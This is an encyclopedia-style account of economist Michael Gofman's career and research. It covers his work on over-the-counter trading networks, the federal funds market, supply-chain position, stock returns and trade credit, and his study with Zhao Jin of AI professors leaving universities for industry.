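# Michael Gofman: career and research of a finance economist, from trading networks to the departure of AI professors

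## Education, posts and early work on trading networks

Michael Gofman is a finance economist who studies how networks of traders and suppliers affect prices and the wider economy. He is a senior lecturer in finance at the Hebrew University Business School in Jerusalem. Before that he was an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and then at the University of Rochester's Simon Business School. His first papers deal with markets in which traders meet in pairs. He later turned to production networks, which link firms to their suppliers. Outside finance, he is best known for a study, written with Zhao Jin, of AI professors who left universities for industry.

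### Career

Gofman holds an MA in economics and an MSc in finance from Tel Aviv University, and an MBA and a PhD in finance from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, according to Hebrew University Business School's *Dr. Michael Gofman*. Before the doctorate he worked as a quantitative analyst at Israel's largest private bank, according to his old Wisconsin biography, preserved in Coursalytics' *Michael Gofman*.

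Gofman's biographies give no years, so this chronology relies on prize announcements, slides and the affiliations on his papers. On 3 December 2010, Morgan Stanley (2010) announced the winners of its first annual prize for financial research by doctoral students. Gofman, still a doctoral candidate at Chicago, was among the runners-up. An early biography from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) lists him as second runner-up and also lists the Arnold Zellner Doctoral Prize. By 9 August 2011, his slides for *A Network-Based Analysis of Over-the-Counter Markets* (2011) carried a Wisconsin address, so he probably completed his doctorate and took his first appointment in about 2011. In spring 2012 he was teaching corporate finance to Wisconsin undergraduates.

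The move to Rochester is harder to date. Gofman's article *Efficiency and stability of a financial architecture with too-interconnected-to-fail institutions* (2017) gives his affiliation as Wisconsin. But journals print papers long after they are finished, so he may have moved before it came out in April 2017. ProMarket's *Michael Gofman* confirms only the order of the two posts. At Rochester he taught corporate finance and "AI & Business". A draft paper from July 2022 lists both Rochester and the Hebrew University, which suggests that he was changing jobs around then. IUCC, Israel's inter-university computing centre, files his February 2024 article under the Hebrew University. An old faculty page, Simon Business School's *Michael Gofman*, still lists him as an assistant professor there, but he has since left Rochester.

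His grants include one from INET, one from the Sloan Foundation and one funded jointly by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research and the National Science Foundation. The INET grant funded his work on trading networks. INET's *A Network-Based Analysis of Financial Markets* describes a project on the causes of financial instability and possible remedies, how the way traders set prices relates to market structure, and whether long chains of middlemen are related to market freezes.

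### Markets without an exchange

In an over-the-counter market, participants trade in pairs, often through middlemen, and not on a central exchange. Bonds, most derivatives, foreign currency and overnight loans between banks trade this way. With no single posted price, the two parties bargain, and what each gets depends on whom else they could have dealt with, as explained by FARFE, a foundation that supports research in financial economics. In slides from 2011, Gofman put over-the-counter derivatives at $604 trillion and bonds at $91 trillion.

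The first welfare theorem, a standard reason economists expect markets to work well, holds that a competitive market leaves no gains from trade unused. It assumes that everyone can trade with everyone. This is roughly true on the New York Stock Exchange, but not where a lender has to know and trust the borrower, or where distance, time zones and language hinder trade. About a thousand banks take part in the US market for overnight loans between banks, but the average bank lends to only 3.3 others. It can reach the rest only through an intermediary, a trader who buys an asset or borrows funds to pass on to someone else.

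So Gofman's question was whether an asset that has to travel through intermediaries ends up with the person who values it most.

### The 2011 model

The model has n traders and one unit of an asset. A trading network maps which traders can deal directly with which others, and every trader can reach every other one, if need be through intermediaries. Whoever holds the asset either keeps it or sells it to one of his partners. The new holder then faces the same choice, and trading stops when somebody prefers to keep it. Everyone knows the whole network and everyone else's valuation. The heart of the model is one equation:

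P_i = max{ V_i , max over partners j of [ V_i + B_i (P_j − V_i) ] }

V_i, a number between 0 and 1, is trader i's private valuation, or what the asset is worth to i if i keeps it. It can differ between traders because of cash needs, hedging or taxes. P_i is what the asset is worth to i once i takes resale into account. P_j is the same quantity for a partner j, and so the most that j would pay. A sale from i to j creates a gain of P_j − V_i. The seller gets a share B_i of that gain, strictly between 0 and 1, and the buyer gets the rest.

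Each P depends on other Ps, so Gofman solves for all the prices in the network together. He starts by setting every P equal to the private valuation V, then applies the equation to everyone and feeds the results back in until they stop changing. This process provably converges to one solution. Prices rise at each step along the chain of sales, and nobody pays more than the highest private valuation in the market, so the model has no bubbles.

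A small example shows the problem. Suppose every B is 0.5 and a seller who values the asset at 0 has two partners. One is A, who values it at 0.6 and would keep it. The other is a middleman who has no use for the asset but can resell it to C, who values it at 1.

- From A the seller gets half of 0.6, which is 0.30.
- The middleman would get half of 1 from C, so the asset is worth 0.5 to him, and he pays the seller half of that, 0.25.

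The seller takes the 0.30, so the asset stops with A, who values it at 0.6. C values it at 1, so 0.4 of value is lost, though nobody has made a mistake. C would pay more for the asset but bargains only with the middleman, who would capture just half of the gain from that sale and would have only that half to share with the seller. If the middleman could capture more than 60% of the gain from C, he would outbid A and no value would be lost.

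If all traders have the same bargaining share b, each extra intermediary with no use for the asset multiplies its resale value by b, so the losses compound. Gofman analyzes a simplified economy in which one trader values the asset at 1, another at v, and everyone else at 0. The asset always reaches the trader who values it most if and only if no two traders need more than log(v)/log(b) intermediaries between them, rounded down to a whole number. With b at 0.5, this limit is two intermediaries when v is 0.2 and zero when v is 0.6.

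For a large market to always be efficient, each trader therefore needs many trading partners. The number needed grows in proportion to the size of the market if v is above b, and with the square root of that size if v is between b² and b. If links form at random and the number per trader grows more slowly than this, the probability that the market is always efficient goes to zero as the market grows.

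### Why more links can do harm

Extra links often help by shortening chains, but they can also make the outcome worse. In a market of the same four people, suppose the middleman deals with all the others and they do not deal with one another. The middleman can get 0.5 from C and only 0.3 from A, so the asset goes from the seller to the middleman to C, who values it most. If the seller and A then open a direct link, the seller again compares 0.30 with 0.25 and sells to A, who keeps the asset. The new link shortens the route to the second-best owner but not the route to the best one, so the asset ends up with someone who values it 0.4 less than C does.

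Gofman gives a formula for this case in a market where one hub trades with everyone and any two other traders are directly linked with probability p. The harmful pattern occurs when the seller is directly linked to the second-best owner and neither is directly linked to the best owner, which has probability p(1 − p)². This probability is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one third. With 1,000 traders, b at 0.5 and v equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected loss is about 0.01% of the top valuation when all trade runs through the hub and about 1.85% when a third of the possible direct links exist.

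In markets without a hub, the expected loss also changes unevenly as traders gain partners. In a 1,000-trader market with random links, it falls from 4.2% when the average trader has 10 partners to 1% at 100, then rises to 1.8% at 300. In another calculation for a market of that size, adding 125,000 links doubled the loss from 0.9% to 1.8%.

In 2011, Gofman argued that central counterparties, which regulators favoured after the financial crisis, could make the allocation of assets worse by making some trading links cheaper. These clearing houses stand between two traders so that neither has to worry about the other defaulting. He also studied hubs that expect a government rescue and so place a premium on risky assets. If the hub is the second-best owner, a large enough premium leads it to buy the asset from everyone and keep it, which is a pure loss. If the hub is only a middleman, the premium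 can help by raising the resale price, which leads the second-best owner to sell.

### The federal funds market

After this theoretical work on made-up networks, Gofman applied the model to the federal funds market, where US banks lend one another reserves overnight without collateral. His data came from 2006, when about $350 billion a day moved through the market. He circulated a draft in October 2012, presented the work in 2014, and published the final version in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in April 2017.

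The data, which Morten Bech and Enghin Atalay had summarised, cover only loans that took place, so they do not show which banks could have traded on a given day but did not. Gofman's October 2012 draft, *Efficiency and Stability of a Financial Architecture with Too Interconnected to Fail Institutions*, uses simulation to recover the full network of possible trading partners. He chose three facts for the simulation to match: banks made 0.7% of all possible pairwise loans on an average day, the busiest borrower had 128 lenders, and the busiest lender had 49 borrowers.

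He then built artificial networks, starting with a handful of fully linked banks and adding new ones one at a time until there were 1,000. Each new bank preferred partners that already had many links, which produced a few giant hubs and many small banks. To simulate a day's trading, he drew a set of valuations, gave each bank in turn one spare unit of reserves, used the equation to trace its path, and recorded every loan along the way. He repeated this with new valuations. The best match came from five starting banks, five links for each new bank and 126 rounds of valuations a day. In the simulated market, the busiest borrower had 122 lenders, the busiest lender had 49 borrowers, and the network's density was 0.63%.

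The model has two free numbers and a choice of bargaining rules and valuation patterns, so matching three targets is weak evidence by itself. The length of the lending chains is a better test because Gofman did not fit the model to it. His simulated chains were slightly longer than the real ones.

In the estimation, Gofman got a good match only with a bargaining rule that gives well-connected lenders a larger share of the gain. The rule sets lender i's share, B_i, at 1 minus 0.5 divided by the number of i's partners, so the share rises from half with one partner to 99.5% with a hundred. When every pair of banks splits the gain equally, reserves take the shortest route, which need not run through the biggest banks, and the simulated hubs never get as busy as the real ones.

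### Efficiency against stability

The Dodd-Frank Act, the US reform law passed after the financial crisis, required regulators to study limits on the size of large financial firms. One possible limit is a cap on the number of a bank's trading partners. To see what such a cap would do, Gofman compared his estimated network with one that had the same number of banks and links, but with the links placed at random so that no bank had more than about 30 partners.

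In the 2012 draft, Gofman estimated the expected loss at 0.05% of the top valuation with the big hubs and 0.57% without them, 11 times as much. Both figures are small, and the lower one is his estimate for the actual market, but he argued that even a small percentage matters in a market of this size.

The draft's stability tests, by contrast, mostly favored the scattered network. When he removed the 100 most connected banks from each network, the loss rose more than thirtyfold, to 1.63%, in the network with hubs, but only to 1.04% in the scattered one. When only the top 50 failed, the network with hubs still did better. In another test, he let the most connected bank fail and assumed that each failed bank had a 10% chance of causing each of its partners to fail. With no government intervention, about 30% of banks failed in the network with hubs and at most 1% in the other.

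Later versions changed the stability result. In August 2014 Gofman told an audience at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge that he had compared the real network with nine alternatives and found that limits on links make contagion more likely, though not steadily so, and make the dangerous banks harder to spot in advance. He concluded that it was not optimal to restrict the big banks' connections. In the abstract of the published 2017 paper, he reversed the result again, writing that restricting interconnectedness improves stability but that the effect is "non-monotonic", meaning that a tighter limit does not always make the system safer than a looser one. Stability also improves when banks must hold more liquid assets, when they can obtain liquidity during a crisis, and when the depositors of failed banks keep their confidence in the banking system.

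The efficiency result held from 2012 to 2017: limits on links lengthen trading chains, and longer chains lose more value. The stability result changed sign twice, which suggests that it depends heavily on how one models the spread of failures. The efficiency result is therefore a more reliable basis for arguments about breaking up big banks.

Evidence from the market for credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, also supports the idea that hubs matter. *OTC Intermediaries* (2018), a working paper that uses every US trade in these swaps from 2010 to 2013, estimates that the exit of one key dealer would raise credit spreads by more than 20%. Mark Paddrik and Stathis Tompaidis also studied these swaps and found that the density of the dealer network significantly affects how much liquidity dealers provide, according to OFR's *Model Shows Network Density Affects Derivatives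 Trade Costs* (2024). Neither result settles whether regulators should cap the hubs, because a dealer whose exit would raise spreads that much is very useful to the market, and its loss would be very damaging.

### Objections

The model depends on middlemen getting less than the whole gain from a resale. Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv, and separately Lawrence Blume and colleagues, had built network models in which traders can make take-it-or-leave-it offers and so capture the whole gain. In those models, the shape of the network does not affect efficiency. Gofman replied in the 2012 draft that the shape does matter once banks split the gain, and that a rule under which they split it reproduces the lending data well.

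The reply is fair, but it concedes a good deal, because the rule that fits best gives the hubs nearly everything, which is close to what the rival models assume. When Gofman imposed an equal split on the same network, the loss rose from 0.05% to 2.18%. By his estimates, then, the market already avoids most of the potential loss, and the big banks' bargaining power contributes more to this than the short chains do.

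A more damaging objection is that Gofman takes the network as given. In *Intermediation and Voluntary Exposure to Counterparty Risk*, Farboodi lets banks choose their partners, and a few giant hubs still form because banks want to capture the middleman's profit. In pursuing it, they lower the total gain and take on too much systemic risk. Altinoglu and Stiglitz (2022) argue in *Collective Moral Hazard and the Interbank Market* that risky banks make themselves too interconnected to fail because they expect the government to step in. In their theory, limits on interconnectedness raise welfare. If either account is right, comparing the existing network with a scattered one leaves out the main harm from the hubs, which is the risk that banks take on to become hubs or because they are hubs.

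Gofman anticipated part of this in a 2012 draft, where he wrote that his method reproduces the market's structure but does not explain how it arose, and that mergers and regulation may also have shaped it. He listed costs he had left out, including bankruptcy costs, lost lending to businesses, and fire sales that harm banks with no direct link to the failed one. He concluded that the big banks are too interconnected to exist only if severe contagion is likely and the expectation of bailouts badly distorts what banks do beforehand. In Farboodi's model and in Altinoglu and Stiglitz's, banks' behaviour before a crisis is distorted in this way. Gofman's estimates cannot be used to test whether those models are right, because they start from a finished network.

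## Supply chains, stock returns and trade credit

Gofman published his two main articles on supply chains in 2020 and 2022, after his work on trading networks, but he began studying the subject much earlier. The first draft of his *Profitability, Trade Credit and Institutional Structure of Production* (2011) dates from September 2008, probably during his doctorate. In it he traced who supplied whom among American manufacturers and worked out how far up the chain each of 990 firms stood.

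In Gofman's trading model, a great deal depended on how many middlemen stood between a seller and the best buyer. In his work on production networks, he similarly counts the supplier-customer links between a firm and the consumer. His page at Hebrew University Business School uses the term "verticonomics" for this approach, meaning the study of the economy's vertical dimension and of how shocks that travel along supply chains affect corporate finance, asset prices and monetary economics.

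He wrote both articles with Youchang Wu, who taught at Wisconsin until 2014 and then moved to Oregon, according to his CV (Wu, 2024). Gill Segal of the University of North Carolina co-wrote the first, which is about stock returns. The second is about trade credit, the time that suppliers give customers to pay.

### Distance from the consumer

In *Production Networks and Stock Returns*, Gofman, Segal and Wu (2020) sort firms into layers by the smallest number of supplier-customer links between a firm and any maker of consumer goods. Those makers are in layer 0, their direct suppliers are in layer 1, and firms that supply layer 1 but nobody in layer 0 are in layer 2.

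University of Oregon's *Study says a firm's supply chain role affects lending, borrowing* gives an example of a supply chain. Intermolecular supplies advanced materials to Micron, which sells memory to Nvidia, which sells graphics cards to Tesla. Intermolecular is therefore three links from Tesla. If Micron also sold directly to a carmaker, Intermolecular would be only two links from a carmaker, even though its own business had not changed. Calculating the measure therefore requires a map of the whole network.

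The map comes from FactSet Revere, a commercial database. American firms have to name customers that bring in more than 10% of their sales, and FactSet's analysts add links from press releases, investor presentations and company websites. After cleaning the data, Gofman and colleagues had 206,264 relationships, many of them with private or foreign firms. They left out financial firms and conglomerates, whose position in a chain is hard to determine, and could place 92% of the remaining American-listed stocks. They recalculated every firm's layer each month and waited to form portfolios until investors could have known about the links.

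The table gives their results for November 2003 to February 2013. The last two columns show how many percentage points a layer's quarterly return rises when annualized productivity growth is one point higher. Labor productivity is output per hour; the Solow residual is the growth in output that extra labor and capital do not account for.

| Layer | Average number of firms | Monthly return | Sensitivity to labor productivity | Sensitivity to Solow residual |
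|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and above | 24 | 1.78% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 74 | 1.41% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 252 | 0.99% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 908 | 0.87% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 694 | 0.73% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1,067 | 0.73% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

An investor who bought the top layer and bet against the bottom one would have earned 1.05% a month. Gofman, Segal and Wu (2017) reported this figure in an early draft, and it also appears in the March 2020 manuscript.

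The gap is large, but three quarters of it arises above layer 3, where there are fewer than a hundred firms. It is also only narrowly significant at the usual 5% level. When the three economists merged the top two layers, the gap shrank and was significant only at the 10% level. The evidence for a difference in sensitivity to productivity is weaker still. In the simple regressions behind the table, the difference is not significant at the 5% level on either measure, and it becomes significant only when they allow the relation to be curved.

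The gap also appears in longer samples. It was about 1.2% a month for 1986 to 2017 in Compustat, which lists only the biggest customers, and 0.63% for 1974 to 2017 in official input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The smaller figure is partly to be expected, because industry tables miss differences between firms in the same industry. Gofman and colleagues found gaps of over 0.9% within each of health care, information technology and industrials.

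In the industry data, though, returns hardly rise until the top layer. They are 1.01% a month in the bottom layer, 1.03% in the layer just below the top, and 1.64% in the top one. So there is good evidence that the firms farthest from consumers earn higher returns, and weaker evidence that returns rise steadily from layer to layer.

### Vertical creative destruction

A firm's distance from the consumer can matter to its shareholders because cheaper equipment from suppliers lowers the value of the equipment the firm already owns. Suppose a clothing maker owns a hundred sewing machines that cost $10,000 each new. Their manufacturer finds a cheaper way to make them, and competition among manufacturers pushes the price down to $8,000. The clothing maker's machines work as well as before, but a rival can now equip a factory for a fifth less, and nobody would pay more than $8,000 for an old machine.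 The clothing maker has lost $200,000 on the machines it already owns.

This loss is vertical creative destruction, in which innovation hurts the innovator's customers down the supply chain. Joseph Schumpeter's original concept of creative destruction described harm to the innovator's competitors.

If productivity rises everywhere at once, the clothing maker also gains, because it produces more and its customers are richer. If that adds $500,000 to its value, it is still $300,000 better off after the loss on its machines. A firm at the top of the chain has no suppliers, so no such loss offsets its gain. In a slump, the effects reverse. New machines become more expensive, so the old ones hold their value and limit the fall in the clothing maker's value.

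Its shares therefore move less with the economy than those of the firm at the top of the supply chain, so investors accept a lower average return on them. The same force that destroys part of a firm's value also makes it cheaper for the firm to raise money.

The effect builds up along the chain. Cheaper steel makes for cheaper sewing machines, which in turn make the clothing maker's existing machines worth less. It also fades with distance, because the machine builder spends only part of its money on equipment and the rest on wages, which cheaper steel does not reduce. In a simplified version of the model, with layers numbered from 0 to N and capital's share of output written as α, a 1% rise in productivity everywhere changes the value of the equipment in layer j by this percentage:

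(1 + α + … + α^N) − (1 + α + … + α^(N−j−1))

The first bracket is the gain from higher demand, which is the same for every firm. The second is the loss from more productive suppliers, and it has more terms the closer a firm is to the consumer. With six layers and α = 0.33, the values from Gofman and colleagues' full model, the formula gives a gain of 0.49% in layer 4, 0.16% in layer 3 and almost nothing in layer 0.

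The full model adds costs of installing equipment and households that decide how much to save. It produces a return gap of 12.5% a year, close to the 11.3% in the data, but only with very risk-averse households. Its annual stock returns also vary far too little, by about 5% compared with nearly 18% in the real market.

### Competition and other tests

Many other factors could explain why a few dozen firms at the top of the chain did well, so the more specific predictions matter more than the return gap itself. The most distinctive predictions concern competition. A supplier with market power does not have to pass on its savings. If the machine builder has no rivals, it can leave its price near $10,000 and take the savings as profit, and the clothing maker's old machines keep their value. Vertical creative destruction should then be weaker and the return gap smaller.

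Gofman and colleagues counted each firm's competitors, its suppliers' competitors, those of its suppliers' suppliers and so on, giving less weight to each further step. They then split every layer in half by this count. The gap was 10.0% a year among firms in the more competitive chains and 4.6% among the others. The margins of error overlap a good deal, so the difference could be due to chance.

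A second version of the test is more convincing. It covers only makers of consumer goods, about a thousand firms, and sorts them into five groups by how much competition their suppliers face. The group whose suppliers face the most competition earned 4.3% a year above the risk-free rate, the group whose suppliers face the least earned 8.7%, and returns rose at every step in between. This pattern is hard to explain by upstream firms being more obscure or risky, since none of these firms is upstream.

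The mechanism works through assets a firm already owns, so the gap should also be wider where those assets make up more of the firm's value, and it mostly is. The gap was 12.0% a year among firms with large inventories and 8.8% among those with small ones. It was 14.0% among firms whose equipment wears out slowly and 6.0% among those whose equipment wears out fast, though that difference nearly disappears when all stocks are weighted equally. There was no gap among firms that rely heavily on organization capital, meaning the know-how of key staff, which suppliers cannot make cheaper.

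The three economists also tested rival explanations. Top-layer firms do not carry significantly more debt than bottom-layer firms, and their shares do not cost more to trade. Top-layer firms are also less central to the network, whereas earlier research had linked high returns to more central industries. The return gap disappeared when the economists assigned firms to layers at random while keeping the size of each layer, so the small number of firms at the top does not create the gap by itself.

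### Trade credit

When a supplier lets a customer pay later, it is in effect making a loan, known as trade credit. According to the University of Oregon, the average nonfinancial firm in North America owes its suppliers about 21% of its annual production costs, while its customers owe it about 15% of its annual sales. Most firms therefore borrow from their suppliers and lend to their customers, which is puzzling if trade credit is just a way for firms with money to help firms without it.

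That simple view is the financing advantage theory. A supplier may lend where a bank would not, because it knows the customer better or can more easily recover its goods if the customer fails. Credit should then flow from financially strong firms to weak ones.

The main alternative is Kim and Shin's recursive moral hazard theory, in which unpaid bills help keep suppliers honest. A firm that supplies materials for chips can save money by cutting corners, and the fault may come to light only when a car breaks down, several firms and many months later. The farther a firm is from the consumer, the longer this delay and the greater the temptation. But if its customers still owe it money when the product fails, it may never collect. A firm's stake in the final product is its net trade credit, the difference between what it is owed and what it owes. The theory implies that this stake should be larger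 for firms farther up the chain. High profits from the chain can also discourage a firm from cutting corners, because it would risk losing them.

Gofman had tested this on 990 firms in his early paper. Firms higher up the supply chain had more net trade credit and more profit relative to their production costs, as the theory implies. He also fitted the theory's equations to the data and estimated that the average chain had a 4% chance of collapse in each round of transactions. This implied an expected return on assets of 16% to 27% a year, depending on the assumed length of a round. He considered the range statistically compatible with plausible returns, but it is high for an average firm.

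In *Trade credit and profitability in production networks*, Gofman and Wu (2022) returned to the question with much better data, covering more than 200,000 supply chains made up of over 5,600 firms between 2003 and 2018. Firms farther upstream borrowed more from their suppliers, lent more to their customers and held more net trade credit. They did so although they seemed to have less financial capacity than the customers they lent to, the reverse of what the financing advantage theory suggests.

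The pattern was weaker among more profitable firms, which fits the idea that profit and unpaid bills are substitutes. It was also weaker in longer chains, where firms tend to be more profitable. Firms that received more credit than others also gave more, almost one for one. Kim and Shin's account would explain this, since a firm that owes its suppliers more must also be owed more to keep the same stake.

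Another possible explanation for that last result is that firms prefer to balance short-term debts with short-term assets. In the 2011 paper, Gofman had found that what customers owed a firm moved closely with what it owed suppliers but barely at all with its revolving bank credit. This counts against the balancing explanation, since revolving credit is also short-term debt, but he could not rule it out because he did not know what either kind of credit cost.

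The financing theory fit the data better during the 2008–09 crisis, when profit margins fell more for upstream firms than for downstream ones and net lending to customers dropped sharply. Gofman and Wu therefore call the evidence for the financing theory "mixed" and their results "generally consistent" with moral hazard. Suppliers probably use credit as a guarantee of good behavior when they can afford to, and stop when they run short of cash.

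Other economists explain trade credit differently. Giannetti's review of the field, *Production Networks and Trade Credit*, identifies two main strands of research, one on expensive credit to customers who cannot borrow elsewhere and the other on cheap credit to customers with the power to demand it. Bargaining power is a problem for Gofman and Wu's interpretation, since a small upstream supplier may wait for its money simply because a big customer insists on it.

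A French law that strictly limited how long firms could take to pay one another offers better evidence of cause and effect, because it imposed the change in payment terms from outside. In *Trade Credit and Supply Chain Relationships*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), a separate group, compared supply relationships before and after the law with those it did not affect. The law made customers and suppliers more likely to end their relationships, especially in upstream links and where the supplier had low margins. If late payment were mainly a burden on suppliers, the law should have made their relationships more stable.

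Those are the places where unpaid bills matter most in Kim and Shin's theory, and Wu and colleagues take the result as support for the incentive view. It is the best evidence so far for Gofman and Wu's interpretation, though a customer that can no longer pay late might also drop a supplier because it has lost a cheap source of funds.

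## The study of AI professors leaving universities, with Zhao Jin

Around 2017, while still working on the first of his supply-chain articles, Gofman noticed news reports about AI professors leaving universities to join technology companies or found startups. Gofman (2021) recalls in *The AI brain drain* thinking that these professors would now pass on less of their knowledge to students and colleagues. He began studying this with Zhao Jin, then his doctoral student at Rochester. They use "AI brain drain" to mean AI professors leaving a university, fully or partly, for a company or their own startup.

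To find out whether the departures did harm, Gofman and Jin looked at the companies that students later founded. Whether founders need expert knowledge was an open question. The economist Edward Lazear had argued in 2004 that entrepreneurs need a balanced set of general skills. Such a founder could hire people who know AI. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, studied AI at university, but Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg dropped out. If general skills are enough, a university's graduates would start just as many AI companies after its AI professors left.

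### Jin, the grants and the drafts

According to Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, Jin finished his doctorate and joined the school in 2020. He is an assistant professor of finance there, and his fields are entrepreneurship, AI, venture capital and mergers.

Jin had won his own grant in 2018 from the Kauffman Foundation, which funds research on entrepreneurship. Stoetzel (2018), in *Announcing the 32 inaugural Knowledge Challenge grantees*, said it was for studying how large companies affect entrepreneurship in an industry. That description better fits Jin's paper on Amazon's search for a second headquarters, in which he found that the prospect of funding or a takeover by a technology giant encourages people to start companies. But ProMarket includes AI among the projects behind the award, and Jin acknowledges the grant in the AI paper. The Sloan Foundation (2020) gave Gofman $50,000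 specifically to investigate how AI professors' departures for industry affect students and their innovative work.

By then a first draft existed under the title *Artificial Intelligence, Human Capital, and Innovation*, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019). Metz (2019) reported its main numbers in the *New York Times*: 153 professors had left completely and 68 in part, and a significant increase in departures reduced the number of AI founders by 13%. By 2021 the count of departures was 211, and the sample covered 363 founders from 69 universities. In July 2022, Gofman and Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022) covered 504 founders from 84 universities.

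The *Journal of Finance* published the final version, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, in February 2024. Its abstract is almost identical to the July 2022 draft's, but the detailed figures in the draft may differ slightly from the published ones.

### Counting the departures

Nobody had counted the departures systematically, so Gofman and Jin built a list from LinkedIn. They searched for profiles that combined the word "professor" with a field of AI, and for the 7,650 people who had reviewed papers or sat on committees for three large AI conferences between 2008 and 2018. They found 14,532 profiles and kept the 4,086 belonging to people who had held a tenured or tenure-track post. They then checked whether each person had moved from a university to a company or had held a company job alongside a university one.

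They found 211 departures from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these professors, 149 joined companies and 62 founded startups. Seventy kept a university post. Only one left in 2004, compared with 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of them, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Carnegie Mellon lost the most, 16, all with tenure.

The professors who left were also increasingly prominent. They accounted for about 5% of the citations to AI professors at the universities they left between 2005 and 2011, and for almost 19% in 2018.

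Losing one professor matters more to a small department than to a large one, so Gofman and Jin divide departures by the number of AI professors at the university. They take that number from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications. They also average over several years, because some professors go on leave or start a company long before they formally resign. For students who graduate in year t, their most important measure is:

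D = [ L(t−6)/F(t−6) + L(t−5)/F(t−5) + L(t−4)/F(t−4) ] / 3

L is the number of tenured AI professors who left in a given year, and F is the number of AI professors at the university that year. A second measure covers the three years before graduation.

A university with seven AI professors, about the average, scores 0.048 if it loses one with tenure in this window. The measure's standard deviation, which gauges how much it typically varies, is only 0.012, equivalent to an average university losing a quarter of one tenured professor.

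Gofman and Jin used LinkedIn to identify departures, but it does not cover every professor. They compared its profiles with the faculty lists of four universities and found 78% of the AI professors at Stanford, 73% at San Diego, 70% at MIT and 65% at Texas, an average of 71%. They do not think these gaps bias the sample in a particular direction. But they took the faculty totals from CSRankings, so every departure they missed makes the share lost look too small. A later study, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, follows 42,000 AI researchers using a fuller source, US Census records of who employs whom.

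### From departures to startups

Gofman and Jin identified the founders through Crunchbase, a commercial database of startups. They classified a startup as AI if Crunchbase listed it under at least one of twelve keywords, such as machine learning, computer vision or robotics. The 504 founders in the sample graduated between 2010 and 2018 and then set up 432 AI startups. Gofman and Jin compared them with 1,531 graduates of the same universities who founded other information technology (IT) startups.

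About a quarter of the AI founders had a PhD, compared with 9% of other founders. AI startups whose founders had more education also raised more money in their average series-A round: $9.3 million for founders with bachelor's degrees, $16.1 million for those with PhDs, and $19.8 million for professors. This fits the idea that academic knowledge helps founders, though those with PhDs differ from the rest in many other ways.

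To estimate the effect of departures, Gofman and Jin use this equation:

ln(1 + founders) = university effect + year effect + β × D + φ × department rank + error

Here "founders" means the number of people who graduated from a university in a given year and later founded an AI startup. The university effect removes the influence of anything permanent about a university, such as Stanford's closeness to Silicon Valley, which might lead it to produce many founders whoever teaches there. The year effect removes the influence of anything that changes at all universities at once, such as growing excitement about AI, or 2018 graduates having had less time than 2010 graduates to start a company. The rank accounts for departments that improve or decline.

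Gofman and Jin compare each university with its own average. They test whether a university that had lost an unusually large share of its AI professors saw its graduates found fewer AI startups than usual, relative to other universities in the same year. A similar regression uses the logarithm of the money that startups raised in their pre-seed, seed and series-A rounds as the outcome. It also controls for the startup's city and founding year and the founder's education.

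### Fewer founders and less money

The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in tenured departures, calculated from the coefficients in the July 2022 draft. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Professors left 4–6 years before graduation | Professors left 1–3 years before graduation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + number of AI founders | −4.6%* | −2.1% |
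| 1 + number of other IT founders | −3.5% | −0.4% |
| Early-stage funding of AI startups | −20%* | −19%* |
| Early-stage funding of other IT startups | +0.3% | +14% |

The fall in funding is calculated from the coefficient β, which is −18.92, and the standard deviation, which is 0.012. Because the equation is in logarithms, the fall is 1 − exp(−18.92 × 0.012) = 1 − exp(−0.227), or about 20%. The average AI startup raised $8.32 million in its early rounds, so the loss is roughly $1.66 million. Departures of untenured professors had no significant effect on either founders or funding.

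The fall in founders that Gofman and Jin describe as nearly 5% is about an eighth of the average count. At least half of the counts are zero, and zero has no logarithm, so they add 1 to every count before taking logarithms. The average count is 0.667, so a 5% fall applies to 1.667 and amounts to about 0.08 founders.

But the size of this effect depends on the arbitrary decision to add 1. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and count-like) data in finance*, show that regressions of this type produce estimates that have no natural interpretation and can even have the wrong sign. They recommend Poisson regression, which is designed for counts, but the July 2022 draft doesn't use it. Gofman and Jin got similar results with the inverse hyperbolic sine, another transformation that accepts zeros, but this is a weak check because it transforms the counts in much the same way as the logarithm.

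The funding effect has a different problem, which is that it seems too large. It looks moderate only because it is stated per standard deviation, and a standard deviation is so small. Taken literally, the equation implies that when an average university loses one of its seven tenured AI professors, its graduates' AI startups raise about 59% less. When Gofman and Jin record only whether any tenured professor left in the window, the estimate is 47%. It is hard to believe that one professor matters this much to companies that students found, on average, more than two years after graduating. The estimate rests on only 238 observations, so its direction is more believable than its size.

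The comparison with other IT startups is meant to rule out a general decline at the universities as the explanation. It works well for funding, since tenured departures four to six years earlier made almost no difference to the funding of other IT startups. It is much less convincing for the number of founders. The estimate for other IT founders is not significant, but it is about three quarters as large as the one for AI founders, and the data are too noisy to show that AI founders were affected more.

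### Which professors and which students

Gofman and Jin favor knowledge transfer as the explanation, meaning that professors pass specialized AI knowledge to students who later found companies. If they are right, losing the professors with the newest and most specialized knowledge should do the most damage.

Gofman and Jin sorted the departing professors by whether they worked on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The estimated effect of losing deep-learning professors was about six times as large as that of losing other AI professors, and only the deep-learning effect was statistically significant. There is no obvious reason why deep-learning professors would teach leadership or project management better than their colleagues, so this is good evidence against the idea that students mainly lost general business skills.

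Tenured departures also did more harm at the ten highest-ranked computer science departments. Outside those ten, the estimated effect on the number of founders was small and not significant. The main result may therefore not apply to ordinary universities.

Among students, the effects were significant for founders with master's degrees and PhDs but not for those with only a bachelor's degree. That makes sense if advanced knowledge matters most, since undergraduates take more basic classes. In his 2021 account of the earlier sample, Gofman wrote that all three groups suffered and that the effect was largest for PhD students.

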